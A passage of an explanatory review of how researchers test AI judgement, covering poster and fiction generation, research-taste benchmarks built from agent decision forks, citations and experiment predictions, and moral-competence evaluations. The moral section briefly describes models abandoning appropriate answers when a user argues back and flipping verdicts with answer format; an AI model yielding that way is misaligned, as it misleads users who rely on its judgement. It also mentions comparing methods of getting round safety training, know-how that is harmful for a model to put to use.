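| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 72.4 | 7.59 | 6.18 |

Every generator scored higher than the award-winning posters on visual organisation but lower on originality. The generators also scored lower on originality in the ADC tasks. ArtArk had the highest overall score in both sets, but in the ADC tasks it led the award winners by only 0.4 points, winning 148 comparisons and losing 141.

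ArtArk's lead deserves some suspicion, because the benchmark's code is hosted under the name ArtArk-AI. The lead also depends on how much originality counts, which Chen and colleagues set at 30% of the overall score. The award winners would score higher overall if originality counted for more than about 43% for the posters, or 36% for the ADC tasks.

No designer scored any of the images. The only human verdicts are those of the award juries, and the judge's scores sometimes differed sharply from them. It gave the winning poster for the Danube swim 67 points and ArtArk's version 82.5. ArtArk's version may have been better, since juries make mistakes. Or the jury may have admired a poster that deliberately makes the reader work, and the judge may have marked it down as badly organised. The shortfall in originality is more believable than ArtArk's lead because it holds for all six generators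 across two very different sets of tasks, but it would be much more convincing if a panel of designers had confirmed it.

The comparison was also demanding because each generator had a single attempt, while the award winners were a tiny selection from a year's work. A generator that loses to the best poster of the year might easily beat an ordinary one.

### Fiction, and how alike models' outputs are

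*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a blind comparison of short fiction passages written in the style of well-known authors by graduates of American creative writing programmes and by several commercial models. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on individual authors' complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages for both quality and faithfulness to the author's style.

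Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés of the flat style that people associate with chatbots, so that style isn't a fixed limit on what the underlying model can write. But the complete works of an author, used for fine-tuning, record thousands of decisions about what to keep, so the taste the model showed may have come from the author. Writing a few hundred words in an established style doesn't test whether a model could find a style of its own or tell which of its ideas would be worth a whole novel.

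Models tend to write alike by default. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared many models' answers to open-ended requests and found that models from different companies often gave strikingly similar ones. Most of the answers to a request for a metaphor about time, for example, compared it to a river.

In their study of bodily feeling, Abe and colleagues found a similar pattern in how models describe their responses to photographs. When the models had to name their three strongest emotions, they mostly chose from the same few, such as calmness and relief, and rarely chose others. Sampling each model several times mostly produced the same emotions again. People's answers varied more, but some of that difference was inevitable because the study had 511 people and only five samples per model.

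### How a good judge can be a bland writer

A system can rank well and still write blandly because ranking only requires it to choose among things that already exist. Suppose a model would recognise opening A, with the haggling over the piano, as better than any description of the house in October light. But when it writes openings itself, it produces something like A only once in 10,000 drafts. If a developer asks for 100 drafts and has the model pick the best, the chance that there's even one such draft in the batch is

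1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. The other 99% of the time, the model will pick the best of 100 descriptions of October light. Its ranking may be faultless, and the result will still be dull.

Developers can use the ranking to train the writer, as they do in preference training, but strong training can make many of its stories open the same way. Suppose openings like A score 2 points higher than the rest. Under Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, weak training towards high scores (β = 1) improves their odds about sevenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 1,350, so the model still almost never writes one. Strong training (β = 5) improves the odds about 22,000-fold, so about 69% of the model's stories, or fourteen in every twenty, would start with a family quarrelling over furniture.

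Real training is more complicated, and developers can reward variety directly. But a judge that compares two openings at a time has no reason to reject any of those fourteen stories, because each is better than the October light opening and the judge never sees the other thirteen. The magazine's editor sees them all, and would want something different by the fifth story with a piano.

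## Tests against later outcomes in research and long tasks

Research taste is the ability to tell which questions and methods are worth pursuing before the results are in. A test can check these judgements against what happened next. A researcher who can run only one of two experiments will often know within weeks whether the one they chose worked, whereas no later event could show that the magazine's editor was wrong to tire of stories about pianos.

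### What a verdict given in advance can show

A model that agrees with experts about a well-known paper may be repeating an opinion from its training text. When a model judges an experiment that nobody has run yet, it can't be repeating a report of the result. Outcomes can also show that a model was right to disagree with experts. If ten reviewers prefer idea A, the model prefers B, and B works, a test against outcomes counts the model's choice as correct, even though a test of agreement would count it as an error.

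The outcome must have been unknown to the model. Suppose a tester asks in 2026 which of two training methods from 2023 worked better. If the model's training text runs to 2025, it may include the papers on both methods and hundreds of later ones that adopted the better method. The model could then pick that method because it looks more familiar, even without having memorised any result. A search tool can also reveal the answer.

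The safest remedy is to test the model on outcomes from after its training ended. A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* suggests taking a model whose training stopped just after the release of DiffPure, a defence against attacks on AI systems, and asking it how to defeat DiffPure. Evaluators would then compare its answer with DiffAttack, a later attack that worked. People from another subfield who didn't know the result could answer the same question.

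Checks for leaked answers can also be wrong. A reader of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, another post on the site, objected that it listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper from December 2025, two months after Anthropic released the model. A false alarm like this makes a model look less capable than it is, and a missed leak makes it look more capable.

### Decision forks in agents' work

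AI agents produce a large supply of outcomes, because developers often run them many times on one task and keep the records. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, used these records to test what they call an agent's taste, meaning its ability to make good decisions in long tasks. They looked for decision forks, which are points where an agent could go in different directions and one of them leads to a better result. Their main procedure runs as follows:

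1. Collect many attempts at the same task.
2. Find one successful and one failed attempt that did equivalent work up to some point and then diverged.
3. Cut the record at that point and describe the two next steps in neutral words.
4. Show a model the task, the record so far and the two options, and ask which is better.
5. Mark the answer correct if it names the branch that did better.

In one task, an agent had to repair a language model after someone had damaged the numbers it uses to represent words. The agent noticed that these numbers were only about 0.59 times as large as those in a healthy, smaller model. It could try finer and finer ways of scaling them up to correct this, or retrain them while leaving the rest of the model alone. Retraining reduced the prediction error from about 10.5 to 7.38, while the best scaled version reduced it only to 10.15.

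Pan and colleagues also took forks from single attempts in which the agent made a detour, choosing an approach that failed and then recovering with another. For example, an agent looking for the exact formula behind a table of numbers had worked out most of it. It tried to explain the remainder with a straight line in the variable X3, which failed, and later with the cosine of X3, which fitted to within a billionth. The model being tested is given the record from before the agent tried the straight line, so it has to spot the mistake earlier than the agent did.

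GPT-5.6 Sol proposed 4,657 forks and rejected most of them, for instance because the difference came from a crash or luck. Four other models then tried to answer the remaining questions from the two options alone. Pan and colleagues dropped every question that all four got right, because its wording gave the answer away. They also dropped any question where the four models didn't all agree with the label after seeing the full record. That left 502 questions, 390 about programming and 112 about AI research.

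Two people reviewed a sample of 100 questions, including some that the filters had removed. They preferred one option in 172 judgements, and 170 of those matched the label. They had already seen the outcomes, so their agreement confirms that the labels fit the records but doesn't show how often people would have chosen correctly in advance.

### Noise in the outcomes

A better result doesn't always mean a better decision. In an invented example, a team runs each branch of a fork three times. Branch A scores 0.62, 0.70 and 0.66, for a mean of 0.66, and branch B scores 0.58, 0.74 and 0.54, for a mean of 0.62. If the team had run each branch only once, it would have seen one of nine possible pairs of scores, and B scores higher in the three pairs that include its 0.74. A judge who always chose A would be marked wrong in a third of these single-run comparisons, even if A really were better.

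Three runs of each aren't enough to show that A is better, either. The means differ by 0.04, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.065, so the gap could easily be chance.

Pan and colleagues compare one attempt per branch. They reduce the noise by pairing attempts with opposite outcomes and by telling the generator to reject forks decided by luck. But their last filter does little to catch lucky branches, because the four models see each branch's score when they judge which did better. Even a model with perfect taste would therefore probably score below 100%, another case of the noise ceiling.

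Another way to reduce noise is to hold everything except the decision constant. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that compares the research taste of AI systems and human experts, does this in a task where entrants choose documents for training a small language model in nine languages. The same program then trains a model on the first 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of each selection, so entrants can't gain an advantage by writing better training code.

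### How well the models chose

Pan and colleagues asked every question twice, once with the options in each order, and gave credit only if the model was right both times. The average below gives programming and research equal weight. The last column covers the 69 forks where an observer would need to see more work before the right choice became clear.

| Model | Average | Programming | Research | Forks needing more work |
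|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.5% | 55.6% | 63.4% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 46.7% | 64.3% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54.0% | 50.0% | 58.0% | 20.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.9% | 47.9% | 59.8% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.6% | 44.4% | 58.9% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.0% | 43.6% | 54.5% | 14.5% |
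| MiniMax M3 | 45.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.3% | 38.5% | 48.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.1% | 25.6% | 54.5% | 18.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 37.7% | 41.5% | 33.9% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 36.6% | 32.1% | 41.1% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 15.7% | 22.6% | 8.9% | 4.3% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so most of the models have some ability to choose well. Grok 4.20 Reasoning did so badly partly because 459 of its 1,004 responses contained no readable answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead calls for some caution because the model also wrote the questions.

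The scores probably understate how often models choose well in ordinary work, because every detour begins with a choice that an agent got wrong, and the first filter removed questions that four models found easy. On programming questions from pairs of attempts, those four models picked the right option 76% to 86% of the time before the filters and 35% to 64% afterwards.

The 14 models averaged 62.3% accuracy when a decisive fact was already in the record and 21.0% when it would emerge only after more work. Pan and colleagues point out that 21.0% is close to the score for random guessing, assuming a new guess each time the order of the options changes. A model that picked an option arbitrarily and kept to it in both orders would score 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its answer on only 11% of all questions, so its 21.7% on the hardest forks suggests that it usually preferred the losing branch.

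A wrong choice isn't necessarily bad judgement, because a sensible judge will choose a branch that later fails if the evidence at the time favours it. GPT-5.5 sorted the forks, with access to the right answers, by how much more an observer would need to see. The last group therefore contains the forks where the record least supported the winning choice. A test made up of such forks would mostly measure whether a model guessed outcomes that nobody could have foreseen.

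More time to reason didn't help either. At its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.2 points lower than at its lowest, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 2.2 points higher, which is within the margin of error.

Pan and colleagues also asked whether taste, as they define it, differs from general programming ability. Across 11 models, scores on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.89, so the question remains open.

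### What training changed

Pan and colleagues then tried to improve taste by training a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. One copy of the model, the teacher, saw the right answer to each programming question and wrote reasoning that led to it. Another copy, the student, learned to produce the same reasoning without seeing the answer. The researchers split the questions into two halves with no tasks in common, trained a student on each half, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the unseen tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%.

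The student also advised a separate agent on 41 programming tasks that it hadn't trained on. The agent succeeded on 14.6% of the tasks without advice, 33.7% with the student's advice, and 39.0% when the advice was always right.

The student improved on new tasks, so it did more than memorise answers, but the improvement doesn't show exactly what it learned. One generator wrote all the options, so the student may have learned how that generator tends to word the losing ones. A tester could check for this by hiding the record and seeing whether the student still beats the original model.

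The advice also contained more than the student's verdict. Pan and colleagues had found the forks in earlier attempts at the same tasks, so each note identified the decision that mattered and an option that had once worked. They didn't test advice that chose between the options at random, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the notes themselves.

### Learning taste from citations

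Many research ideas can't be checked with a test suite, so researchers often use citations as the outcome instead. Tong and colleagues trained a model judge on pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with far more citations than the other. They drew the pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024 on the preprint server arXiv. The judge received a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 for choosing the other, which made the kinds of reasoning that led to right choices more likely.

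They tested the trained judge on papers and measures it hadn't seen. These are the results for a version based on Qwen3-30B, with answers counting as correct only if they were right in both orders:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Scores from reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
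| Attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Physics citations, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics citations, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |

The improvement held for papers published after the underlying model's release, which the model can't have read in its original training. There was also a smaller improvement in unseen fields. But GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model, scored 81.6% on the test in the first row, so high accuracy didn't require special training.

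To check whether the judge was simply recognising famous laboratories, Tong and colleagues assembled 541 pairs of papers, each pair linked to the same faculty member and from the same subfield and quarter. They controlled for topic with another 245 pairs of closely similar papers. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so a preference for certain authors, institutions or broad topics can't explain the whole gain.

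Some of the largest gains are less impressive than they look. Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, from 5.3% to 61.9%, but much of this gain may come from learning to ignore the order in which the papers are presented. A score far below 25% usually means that a model keeps choosing the same position whichever paper is there.

### Whether citations measure quality or fashion

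In an example from the paper, the trained judge compares two new papers by topic, practical relevance and "citation momentum". It picks one partly because that paper's subject will probably stay popular for longer. This is sensible reasoning about popularity, which was the task, but it provides little evidence of whether either paper is right.

The tests on other measures leave open whether the judge detects quality or popularity. Reviewers read the papers and look for faults, so agreement with their scores suggests that the judge detects some quality. But the judge predicted online attention nearly as well, which we would expect if it had learned what people like to talk about. The control for topic rules out only broad fashions as an explanation. Within a topic, a method with a memorable name and a simple procedure may attract more citations than a more careful one.

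Trehan and Chopra (2026) argue in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that citation counts reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, journal prestige and network effects more than quality. Tong and colleagues accept that citations are imperfect and that their controls can't remove every bias. They also note that some important papers attract few citations at first. Suppose paper X receives 40, 30, 10 and 5 citations in its first four years, and paper Y receives 5, 15, 30 and 45. X leads by 70 to 20 after two years, but Y leads by 95 to 85 after four, so the correct answer in a citation-based test depends on when the citations are counted.

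A more revealing test would use pairs in which citations and later checks favour different results, such as a famous result that failed to replicate and an obscure one that held up. If the judge chose the famous result every time, it would have learned to predict which results become popular.

The same problem applies to the ideas that Tong and colleagues' second model proposes. Three other language models chose its ideas over those of the same model before training in 81.5% of comparisons, but nobody has carried the ideas out. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that judgements of research ideas often reverse once someone tries the ideas.

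Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, combine citations with other statistics in an answer key for 300 papers from six disciplines. Citations make up 29.5% of a paper's score, the journal's standing 15.3%, and collaboration, measured by the number of authors and countries, 10.1%. One physics paper from 1998 scores 46.4 out of 100 overall but only 13.8 for collaboration. The same text with the highest possible collaboration score would gain 8.7 points overall.

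Ten models tried to predict these scores. Several improved considerably when they could query databases for citation counts and journal details, but this isn't evidence of taste, because the databases contain part of the answer key. On novelty, new combinations of concepts, and disruptiveness (how far a paper breaks with earlier work), the models' scores had almost no correlation with the answer key, with or without the databases. The models may be unable to recognise originality, or the statistics may not measure it. Gao and colleagues suggest adding human experts as a next step, which would help to decide between these explanations. The papers also date from 1996 to 2023, so a model's training data may include information about how they were received.

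### Comparing models with a research community

Research taste also includes coming up with ideas worth pursuing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, asked them to write proposals, and compared the proposals with what researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total.

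For citations, the measure is the number of earlier papers that both documents cite, divided by the number that at least one cites. If a proposal cites 20 papers, a 2026 paper cites 30, and 10 are on both lists, the overlap is 10/40, or 0.25. Zhong and colleagues match each proposal with its closest paper and each paper with its closest proposal, then combine the two averages so that the score is high only if both are. A model therefore can't do well by writing 300 versions of one proposal that closely matches a paper.

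To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A model judge then decides under which headings two documents agree. Rarer agreements count for more. The weight of a heading is −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that agree with some other human paper under that heading. In machine-learning systems, agreement on the problem (p ≈ 0.28) has a weight of about 1.8, and agreement on the approach (p ≈ 0.04) has a weight of about 4.6.

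On average, the models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level, measured by how well the 2026 papers match one another, is only about 19% for citations and 12% for ideas, so the models' absolute match rates were roughly 5% and 2%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Someone who published in August 2026 could have read papers from that spring, while the agents saw nothing after 2025. Researchers also meet at conferences and read each other's drafts, so their papers may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to taste.

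Exposure to the 2026 papers during training doesn't seem to have helped. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, which finished training before 2026, reached about 26% of the human level on ideas. The four later models, whose training data may have included some of those papers, reached only 14%. Giving agents a topic, a map of the field or access to each other's proposals made little difference to matching, nor did generating up to 17 times as many proposals.

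The models were more likely to choose the same problem as a human paper than the same solution. For example, some networks contain many specialised parts called experts, and fetching them from memory takes time. One human team retrained the component that picks experts so that it would favour recently used ones. A proposal from Qwen3.8-27B addressed the same problem but left the network unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need. (Another proposal from the same model did match the human approach.)

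Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in turning a known problem into a concrete approach. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash fit this conclusion, since it matched some problems but almost no research plans. The results for Llama 4 Scout fit less well, because it reached about a third of the human level in every category. Human papers also match one another far less often on approaches than on problems.

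### Whether a community is the right standard

A proposal that resembles no 2026 paper might be a bad idea, or it might be a good one that nobody had thought of. To find out, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a counterpart on the other side. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Documents | Overall | Feasibility | Expected success |
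|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that match a human paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| The papers they match | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Proposals that match no human paper | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Papers that match no proposal | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |

Zhong and colleagues argue that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities, mainly because reviewers thought them least likely to succeed. The reviewers' judgements are reasonable evidence about the average proposal, but the overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals differ by only 1.3 points, and each group contains just 48 proposals. An average is also a poor measure of rare successes. If one unmatched proposal in 50 were a breakthrough, the other 49 could still make the group look poor.

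The reviewing wasn't fully blind either, since 86% of the reviews of proposals identified them as the work of AI. Researchers could also drop failed ideas before publishing, whereas nobody had tried the proposals. Most importantly, expected success is another opinion given in advance. To learn whether the unmatched ideas were worse, someone would have to carry out a sample of them.

The differences between models raise more doubt about matching human ideas as a standard. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. They rated DeepSeek-V4-Flash highest, at 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. When the agents chose their own topics in machine-learning systems, DeepSeek's idea-matching score was 0.9%, compared with Llama's 4.3%. A measure of taste shouldn't rank the worst-rated model first, although six models are too few to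 establish a trend.

Trehan and Chopra avoid treating human choices as correct. They took 19 machine-learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026, after the stated training cutoffs of the models they tested, and extracted the next steps the authors recommended. They paired these with plausible next steps from similar papers to make 80 questions. One question concerns a project that trains AI to search biomedical papers. The project's authors wanted to add tools, such as one for following citations, while the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the system's decisions. Both seem sensible, and nobody had tested either.

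Eight models saw each pair of options in both orders. Depending on the model, they chose the authors' option both times on 45.0% to 67.5% of the questions and the alternative both times on 15.0% to 36.2%. They mostly stuck with the alternative when the researchers reworded the prompt. At least four models consistently rejected the authors' choice on 24 of the 80 questions, so some of the disagreement reflects preferences that models share. In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' option 61% of the time, though they saw each pair in only one order.

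A high score on these questions would be weak evidence of good judgement. A program that always picked the option more similar to the project's description would choose the authors' option on 80% of the pairs, more often than any of the models did. Trehan and Chopra therefore call their measure "author alignment" rather than accuracy.

Researchers in the same field may also have different tastes. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had two PhD students and three language models each rate 2,000 research ideas, then trained a separate reward model on each one's ratings. The reward model trained on the first student's ratings ordered pairs of ideas as the second student did 74.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the one trained on the second student's own ratings and 45.8% to 62.0% for those trained on the language models' ratings. The two students had much more in common with each other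 than with the language models, though two students can't represent a field.

Some benchmarks use expert opinion as the answer key. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers which they preferred after discussing their disagreements. They estimate that human researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from conference submissions and used reviewers' soundness scores as the answer key. Zhong and colleagues report that *SoundnessBench* found that models rate unsound ideas as sound. These tests show that models and experts judge proposals differently, but not which of them would be right about the results.

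### Predicting experimental results

Several groups have asked models to predict the results of experiments, which researchers can check by running them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can tell which of two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, will score better on a set of benchmarks. Off-the-shelf versions of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with an agent retrieving relevant papers for them. The researchers also tested their own system on new, unpublished projects, which is a strong safeguard against leaked answers.

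They had expected language models to become better than experts at this task, because a model can read far more experimental results than any person. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach with smaller models, training them to predict which of two ideas from public leaderboards scored higher. Leaderboard scores are closer than citations to what a researcher wants to know, although they also depend on how carefully each team implemented its idea.

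Outside AI research, *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the outcomes of 405 experiments from recent work in physics, biology and chemistry. Models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of how confident they said they were. Human experts' confidence matched their accuracy. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they thought nobody could predict without an experiment, and about 80% on those they thought most predictable.

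Calibration matters in a laboratory because a chemist who knows which predictions to trust can skip some experiments and spend the money on the rest. If a model's predictions are right one time in five and its confidence doesn't indicate which ones, she still has to run every experiment.

Results from social science sound more encouraging. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues. According to that paper's title, language models can predict the results of social science experiments. These results may be easier for models to predict because their training text contains much more about how people behave than about how a particular new compound behaves.

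### Why the findings conflict

Tong and colleagues' judge picks the more cited paper 83% of the time, while Zhong and colleagues' agents reach 18% of the human level on ideas. These results are compatible because choosing between two abstracts is much easier than coming up with an approach that some team will publish next year. Similarly, a model may recognise a good story opening and still almost never write one. Tong and colleagues also left out close calls by choosing pairs in which one paper had far more citations.

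The results on experiments are harder to reconcile. In 2025, models did no better than guessing at predicting which AI method would win, yet in 2026 most of the models in Pan and colleagues' test did clearly better than chance at forks in an agent's work. The newer models may be more capable, but they also saw a long record of what the agent had already tried, which often contained the decisive fact. The 2025 models were given a short description of two ideas, which provides much less information.

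Studies also conflict on whether models can detect when they are likely to be wrong. In *SciPredict*, the models' stated confidence was useless for this. But Pan and colleagues found that two models wrote the longest reasoning at the forks where they did worst, and suggest that the models recognise hard decisions. Both findings could be true if difficulty affects a model's processing without affecting its stated confidence. Or the models may write more only because the records at those forks give them more to discuss. Testers could check whether reasoning length predicts errors better than stated confidence does on the same questions.

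Differences in the answer keys probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Researchers could measure how much by having the same models and experts rank a few hundred unpublished ideas, then carrying out all of them. Several years later they would have expert opinions, experimental results and citation counts for every idea. If a model predicted the citations well and the results badly, it would have learned what researchers like to cite but not which ideas work.

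## Tests of moral, legal and economic judgement

A moral or legal judgement can't be checked like a research idea, which a laboratory can carry out to see whether it works. No experiment can show whether advice on telling a dying friend the truth was right, and an appeal court that reviews a ruling only produces another ruling. Testers in these fields mostly have to work from a model's verdicts, its reasons, and how both change when a detail of the case changes.

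### The facsimile problem

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini, May and others, *Nature*, February 2026) sets out the main difficulties. The first, called the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Stanford University's *Moral evaluations*, a set of slides from a class on the paper, includes a photograph of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Hans was really watching for the moment when his questioner relaxed, and he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

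To catch an imitation, a tester needs a case that resembles a familiar one but calls for different reasons. The roadmap's example is sperm donation within a family. In one such case, a man donates sperm to his father and his father's new wife, who can't have children together. The child will be genetically the man's son but will grow up as his half-brother.

The usual objections to incest don't apply to this donation, even though it sounds like incest. Nobody has had sex with a relative, and the child's genetic parents aren't related, so there is no added risk of inherited disease. A model that condemns the donation on those grounds has judged incest instead of the case it was given. It could still object for reasons that fit the case, such as the pressure on a son whose father asks him for this. The tester therefore has to read the model's reasons, because the verdict "inappropriate" could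 be a stock reply or a considered one.

Haas and colleagues also look at what happens when a user argues back. The user, rather than the model, is doing the judging if the model gives up an appropriate answer when the user rebuts it, or reaches one only after the user has supplied the evidence for it.

### Many considerations and many moralities

The roadmap's second difficulty is moral multidimensionality. A moral decision depends on many considerations, some moral and some not, and their importance changes with the context. May's example is simple because only one detail matters, the surprise party that makes it acceptable to lie to one's spouse. A case with ten details that could each go either way has 2^10, or 1,024, versions. Testing one change at a time requires only ten new versions, but it misses pairs of details that matter only together.

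Models also change their answers for no good reason. According to UAB Reporter, the roadmap cites research in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they wrote a short reply or picked from a list. This complicates every test that changes a detail of a case. If a model changes its verdict in 15% of cases when a tester only rewords them, and in 20% when the tester changes an important detail, most of the changes in the second group may have nothing to do with that detail.

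The third difficulty is pluralism, meaning that moral norms differ between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues think developers may need a worldwide effort to build tests for particular cultures. They also suggest models should be able to work with several sets of moral beliefs, especially if most applications come to run on a few commercial models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this flexibility as a difficulty for testers, since a model that can answer from incompatible moral standpoints may have no stable standpoint of its own.

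Both points are fair, and a test can tell the two cases apart. A model shows knowledge of different positions when it explains what a Catholic hospital and a secular one would each say about a treatment, but not when it changes its own advice because the user sounds annoyed.

Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory tests. Adversarial tests, like the sperm donation case, are designed to make an imitation fail. Confirmatory tests look for evidence of competence, such as verdicts that change with the relevant considerations across many versions of a case. Both are useful because a model can pass an adversarial test by luck, and a model that gives good verdicts on a thousand ordinary cases may still be repeating what people usually say about them. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

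### Whether people would pass

A student in the Stanford class asked whether anyone could prove that humans have moral competence by the same standard. Psychologists have reported that even smells can affect people's moral judgements, and most people have given in to a friend who argued harder than they did. It's hard to see why inconsistency would show a lack of moral competence in a model but not in a person.

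The simplest way to deal with this is to give people the altered cases too. If a third of those people also confuse the sperm donation with incest, the same mistake by a model doesn't show that it lacks something people have.

But there are reasons to test models more thoroughly than people, even with the same pass mark. Before a new colleague makes a single hard decision, we already know that she grew up among other people, has a brain like ours, and has probably kept promises when it was hard to. We have little comparable background on a model, so the tests have to supply most of the evidence. A model's errors may also be harder to anticipate. People know that they judge badly when they're tired or angry, but few would guess that offering a list of answers could reverse a model's verdict. And a widely used model could repeat an odd opinion about sperm donation to thousands of people, far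 more than the few families one person's opinion would affect.

### What existing tests leave out

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested language models on ethics. Most of them looked at verdicts on short, prepared cases:

| What the papers did | Number of papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used fixed cases | 66 | 96% |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
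| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 | 48% |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 | 41% |
| Tested how the model weighed morally relevant features | 23 | 33% |
| Tested whether the model knew it needed more information | 3 | 4% |
| Gave the model raw information to sift | 1 | 1% |

The last row matters most for judgement. A test might ask, "Your cousin is getting your mother, who has dementia, to sign cheques. Should you step in?" Whoever wrote the question has already noticed the problem. In ordinary life, a daughter might ask a model to turn forty family emails into a visiting rota. In the twenty-third email, her cousin thanks everyone for their patience while Mum "sorts out the money side", and in the thirty-first, Mum can't remember going to the bank. A good adviser would make the rota and also raise a concern about Mum's money. Snoswell and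 colleagues say that 99% of the model's work is already done in a prepackaged case, so the test covers only the last 1%.

The one exception in the survey placed agents in text adventure games, where they had to pick out what mattered as the story went along.

Judging well also includes knowing when to ask for more information. The emails don't show whether the cousin has a legal power of attorney, and a sensible adviser would want to know before accusing him. Most tests can't give credit for asking because they allow the model only one reply.

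Snoswell and colleagues also object to reference answers. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most complicated moral questions, and that combining their answers can produce nonsense. In an invented example, three nurses consider whether one of them should report a colleague's mistake. They agree that she should report it only if the mistake was dangerous and reporting it would prevent another mistake.

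| | Was it dangerous? | Would reporting help? | Should she report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each nurse's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. If a test uses the majority's answers as its key, any model that gives consistent answers will lose at least one mark.

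They would prefer to test whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable agent's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can give adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. This is a better target, though people will also disagree about where the acceptable range ends. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) goes further and proposes to measure competence by structural conditions on a model's judgements, without comparing them with human ones. This avoids the argument over which answers are correct, but a model could judge consistently and still hold fanatical views.

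The survey found no paper that checked whether a model's justification was the basis for its verdict. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so lead to different conclusions about the same models.

### Burying the relevant facts

Kilov and Lazar had already tried to fix some of these problems in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025). The paper split moral competence into five skills: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighting them, connecting them with moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising what information is missing. It compared six leading models with professional philosophers and with people who had no special training.

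The models generally did better than untrained people on the usual short cases. The researchers then wrote new cases with the relevant features scattered among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people on these.

This is good evidence that tests with tidy cases overestimate models' judgement. The cause of the failures is less clear, because the second set of cases was also new, and a model may handle familiar dilemmas better because it has seen them discussed. The cleanest test would present the same new case both as a question about the cheques and as forty emails. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding a fact in a long document. But a model that can find the email about the bank when asked may still not recognise, while writing a rota, that the email matters.

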